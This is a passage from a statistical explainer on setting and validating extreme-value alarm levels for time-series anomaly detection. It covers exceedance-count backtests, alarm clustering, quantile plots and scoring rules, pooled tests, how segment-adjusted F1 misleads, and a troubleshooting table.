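In an alarm, the current chance of an exceedance replaces N_u/n. Suppose this chance is 0.9% in a quiet spell and 20% just after an exceedance. With the hand-worked tail and q = 0.0001, the alarm level is 24.6 in the quiet spell and 45.7 just after an exceedance, compared with a fixed level of 28.9.

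Ross and Markwick tested four versions on S&P 500 losses, the VIX volatility index, wind gusts at High Bradfield in England and daily deaths from terrorism. They scored each version by its predictive log-likelihood on later exceedances. The version with a flexible h and varying scales scored best on all four datasets. Compared with the simplest version, it raised the score from −46.6 to −33.5 for the S&P 500, but only from −1,525.4 to −1,519.2 for terrorism. The largest held-out excess always fell inside the 90% prediction interval, though for the VIX it was 49 against a median forecast of 14.

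All four versions are self-exciting, so the tests do not show how much the approach gains over a constant exceedance rate or a volatility filter. The split for the wind data is also unclear, because the test period is supposed to be the last ten years but the record covers only 1975 to 1984.

### Counting the alarms

For any forecast, the basic check is to run it on n readings that played no part in the fit, and compare the number of alarms with qn. With q = 0.0001 and 15,000 readings, a correct forecast gives 1.5 alarms on average. If the readings are independent, the count follows a Poisson distribution almost exactly:

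| Real risk | Expected alarms | No alarms | At most one | Five or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of q | 0.15 | 86% | 99% | almost never |
| q | 1.5 | 22% | 56% | 2% |
| Three times q | 4.5 | 1% | 6% | 47% |

Five is the lowest number of alarms that a correct forecast reaches less than 5% of the time. A test that rejects the forecast at five or more alarms misses a tripled risk more than half the time. The test also cannot detect an alarm level that is far too high, because a correct forecast often gives no alarms either. With 100,000 readings, a correct forecast gives ten alarms on average and 16 or more about 5% of the time, while a forecast with twice the intended risk gives 16 or more about 84% of the time.

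Carl and colleagues forecast Zurich's electricity demand between 10 and 11 in the morning for 2,060 days. Demand passed the 1-in-365-day level on six days, when 5.6 were expected, and the 1-in-3,650-day level on two, when 0.56 were expected. The second count is compatible with a real risk anywhere from 0.4 to 13 times the intended one.

Exceedance counts on financial data are often much further from the expected number. *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* (2024) compared estimated quantiles with the following eight years of data. The expected count was 20, but the average was between 36 and 38 for each of three estimators, and the highest count was 111. One of the estimators was the plain empirical quantile, so extrapolation does not explain the excess. The paper suggests that the distribution probably changed over the 16 years of fitting and testing.

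Clustering also makes the test reject correct forecasts too often. If alarms come in clusters whose sizes are geometric with a mean of five, 15,000 readings contain only 0.3 clusters on average. A correct forecast then gives no alarms 74% of the time and five or more 12% of the time, so the test rejects it six times as often as the table implies. Counting clusters instead of alarms solves this, but the expected number of clusters is θqn, where θ is the value at the alarm level, which may differ from the value at u.

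### Do the alarms bunch?

A correct conditional forecast already accounts for whatever made the last spike likely, so its alarms should be independent. If they cluster, the forecast is wrong even when the total number of alarms is right. Clustering doesn't make a marginal forecast wrong, because q sets only the average rate of alarms, but it does mean that a conditional forecast would do better.

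This check needs only a few alarms. Ten alarms in 100,000 readings have nine gaps between them, and each gap has about a 1% probability of being shorter than 100 readings by chance. The probability of at least one such gap is about 9%, but the probability of two or more is less than 0.4%.

### Plotting the excesses

A quantile plot checks the fitted curve itself. The forecaster sorts the N_u excesses and plots the j-th smallest against the value that the fit implies for it,

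(σ/ξ)[(1 − p_j)^(−ξ) − 1], with p_j = j/(N_u + 1).

Points near the diagonal indicate a good fit, and points that climb away from it at the top indicate a heavier tail than the fitted one. If σ varies with time, the forecaster first converts each excess y to (1/ξ) ln(1 + ξy/σ), which should follow a standard exponential distribution. Belzile and Davison describe simulating samples from the fitted GPD and refitting each one to get bands that show how far points may stray by chance. For the Padova rainfall, every point above the threshold that EQD chose lay inside such bands, but the bands were very wide at the top.

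The plot also ends well short of the alarm level. Under the fit, the largest of 20 excesses from the hand-worked tail is about 8.4, which is a reading of 18.4, while the alarm level is 28.9. For SPOT, the plot should also include the values that raised alarms.

### Scoring the forecast

The pinball loss is the natural score for ranking competing forecasts of z_q, but at such rare levels chance often decides the ranking. In the hand-worked batch, the GPD with ξ = 0.2 gave an alarm level of 28.9, and an exponential fit with the same mean excess gave 23.2. If the GPD is exactly right, readings exceed the lower level three times as often as intended. Even then, the lower level gets the better pinball loss in about one in five samples of 15,000 independent readings.

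The tail-weighted score that Northrop and colleagues used to choose thresholds can also check forecasts, and it uses more of the data. With its validation threshold at the 98% quantile, it uses the sizes of about 300 of the 15,000 readings, and the wrong forecast scores better than the right one about one time in ten. The gain is limited because most of those 300 readings lie far below the alarm level. The score also needs a forecast of the whole tail, so it can't check a system that outputs only an alarm level.

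### Easier levels and many series

Testing at q = 0.01 gives 150 expected alarms in 15,000 readings, enough to detect an error of about 20% in the risk. This helps in checking forecasts of rarer spikes only if the curve that fits at that level is also accurate for them. In the earlier Gaussian example with u at the 90% quantile, the error in the level for q = 0.001 adds only one alarm to an expected 15. No test would detect that difference, but the same fit had 17 times the intended risk at q = 0.000001.

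Pooling series adds data without changing the target level. Over 200 series of 15,000 readings each, correct forecasts with q = 0.0001 give 300 alarms on average. If the true risk is three times the forecast, the average is 900. The calculation assumes that the series are independent, but one outage can set off alarms in dozens of servers at once, as one hurricane did at neighbouring wave sites.

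Errors in different series can also cancel. If half the series have twice the intended risk and the other half never raise an alarm, the total is still 300. Counting the series with no alarms would reveal the problem, because there would be about 105 instead of about 45.

Estimation error also affects the result of a pooled test of newly calibrated streams. If the tail is exactly exponential, each stream has 20 peaks, and only σ is misestimated, then for q = 0.0001 the average real risk across the streams is 1.8 times q. This is because alarm levels that are too low add more alarms than levels that are too high remove. An excess of alarms may therefore come from having too few peaks, even if the model is right.

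### Incident labels answer a different question

Published tests of anomaly detectors usually compare alarms with labelled incidents and report precision, recall and F1. None of these measures whether ordinary readings exceed the alarm level with probability q. A perfectly calibrated level has poor recall if the incidents stay within the normal range, as happened with SPOT on the internet companies' data.

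A badly calibrated alarm level can also have a higher F1 than a well-calibrated one. Many tests apply segment adjustment, which counts every reading in an incident as detected if at least one of them raised an alarm. Suppose 10,000 readings include five incidents of 100 readings each. With segment adjustment, a level with q = 0.0001 that catches three incidents and raises one false alarm has an F1 of 0.75. A lower level that catches four incidents and raises about 48 false alarms has an F1 of 0.84. The lower level may well be the better choice for an operator who can handle 48 false alarms, but its risk is 50 times the stated 0.0001.

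Segment adjustment can give random guessing a high score. A detector that raises alarms at random on 2% of readings has an 87% chance of hitting a given incident. Its F1 is about 0.77 with the adjustment, higher than the calibrated level's, and 0.03 without it.

*Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* reports an F1 of 95.3% on server data with SPOT's alarm level. A heading in its description of thresholding mentions segment-level adjustment, but the text gives only the pointwise rule, so it is unclear which the F1 reflects. The other headline measure, AUROC, depends only on how well the scores rank anomalous readings above normal ones, so the alarm level does not affect it.

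### Symptoms and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too many alarms soon after calibration | Too few peaks for a reliable fit | Start with a lower u and raise it as peaks accumulate |
| Too many alarms, and more as the stream gets longer | The fit leaves out alarms, which shortens the tail, or u is too low for the chosen q | Add alarms confirmed as normal to the fit, or correct the likelihood for the missing values; raise u |
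| Alarms in bunches | The spread of the data changes, or events last for several readings | Divide by a forecast of the spread; count each run as one event |
| An alarm that never stops | The level jumped past z_q, and the moving average ignores alarms | Restart the window after three alarms in a row |
| No alarms at all | Chance, if qn is below about 3; a spike in the calibration batch; incidents within the normal range | Test at q = 0.01; clean the batch and refit; model the daily pattern |
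| An alarm level that jumps | One new peak changes a shape estimated from few peaks | Lower u; keep ξ constant or pull it towards a value shared with similar series |
| An alarm level that never falls | Old peaks or old counts remain in the fit | Take the peaks, N_u and n from the same recent stretch |
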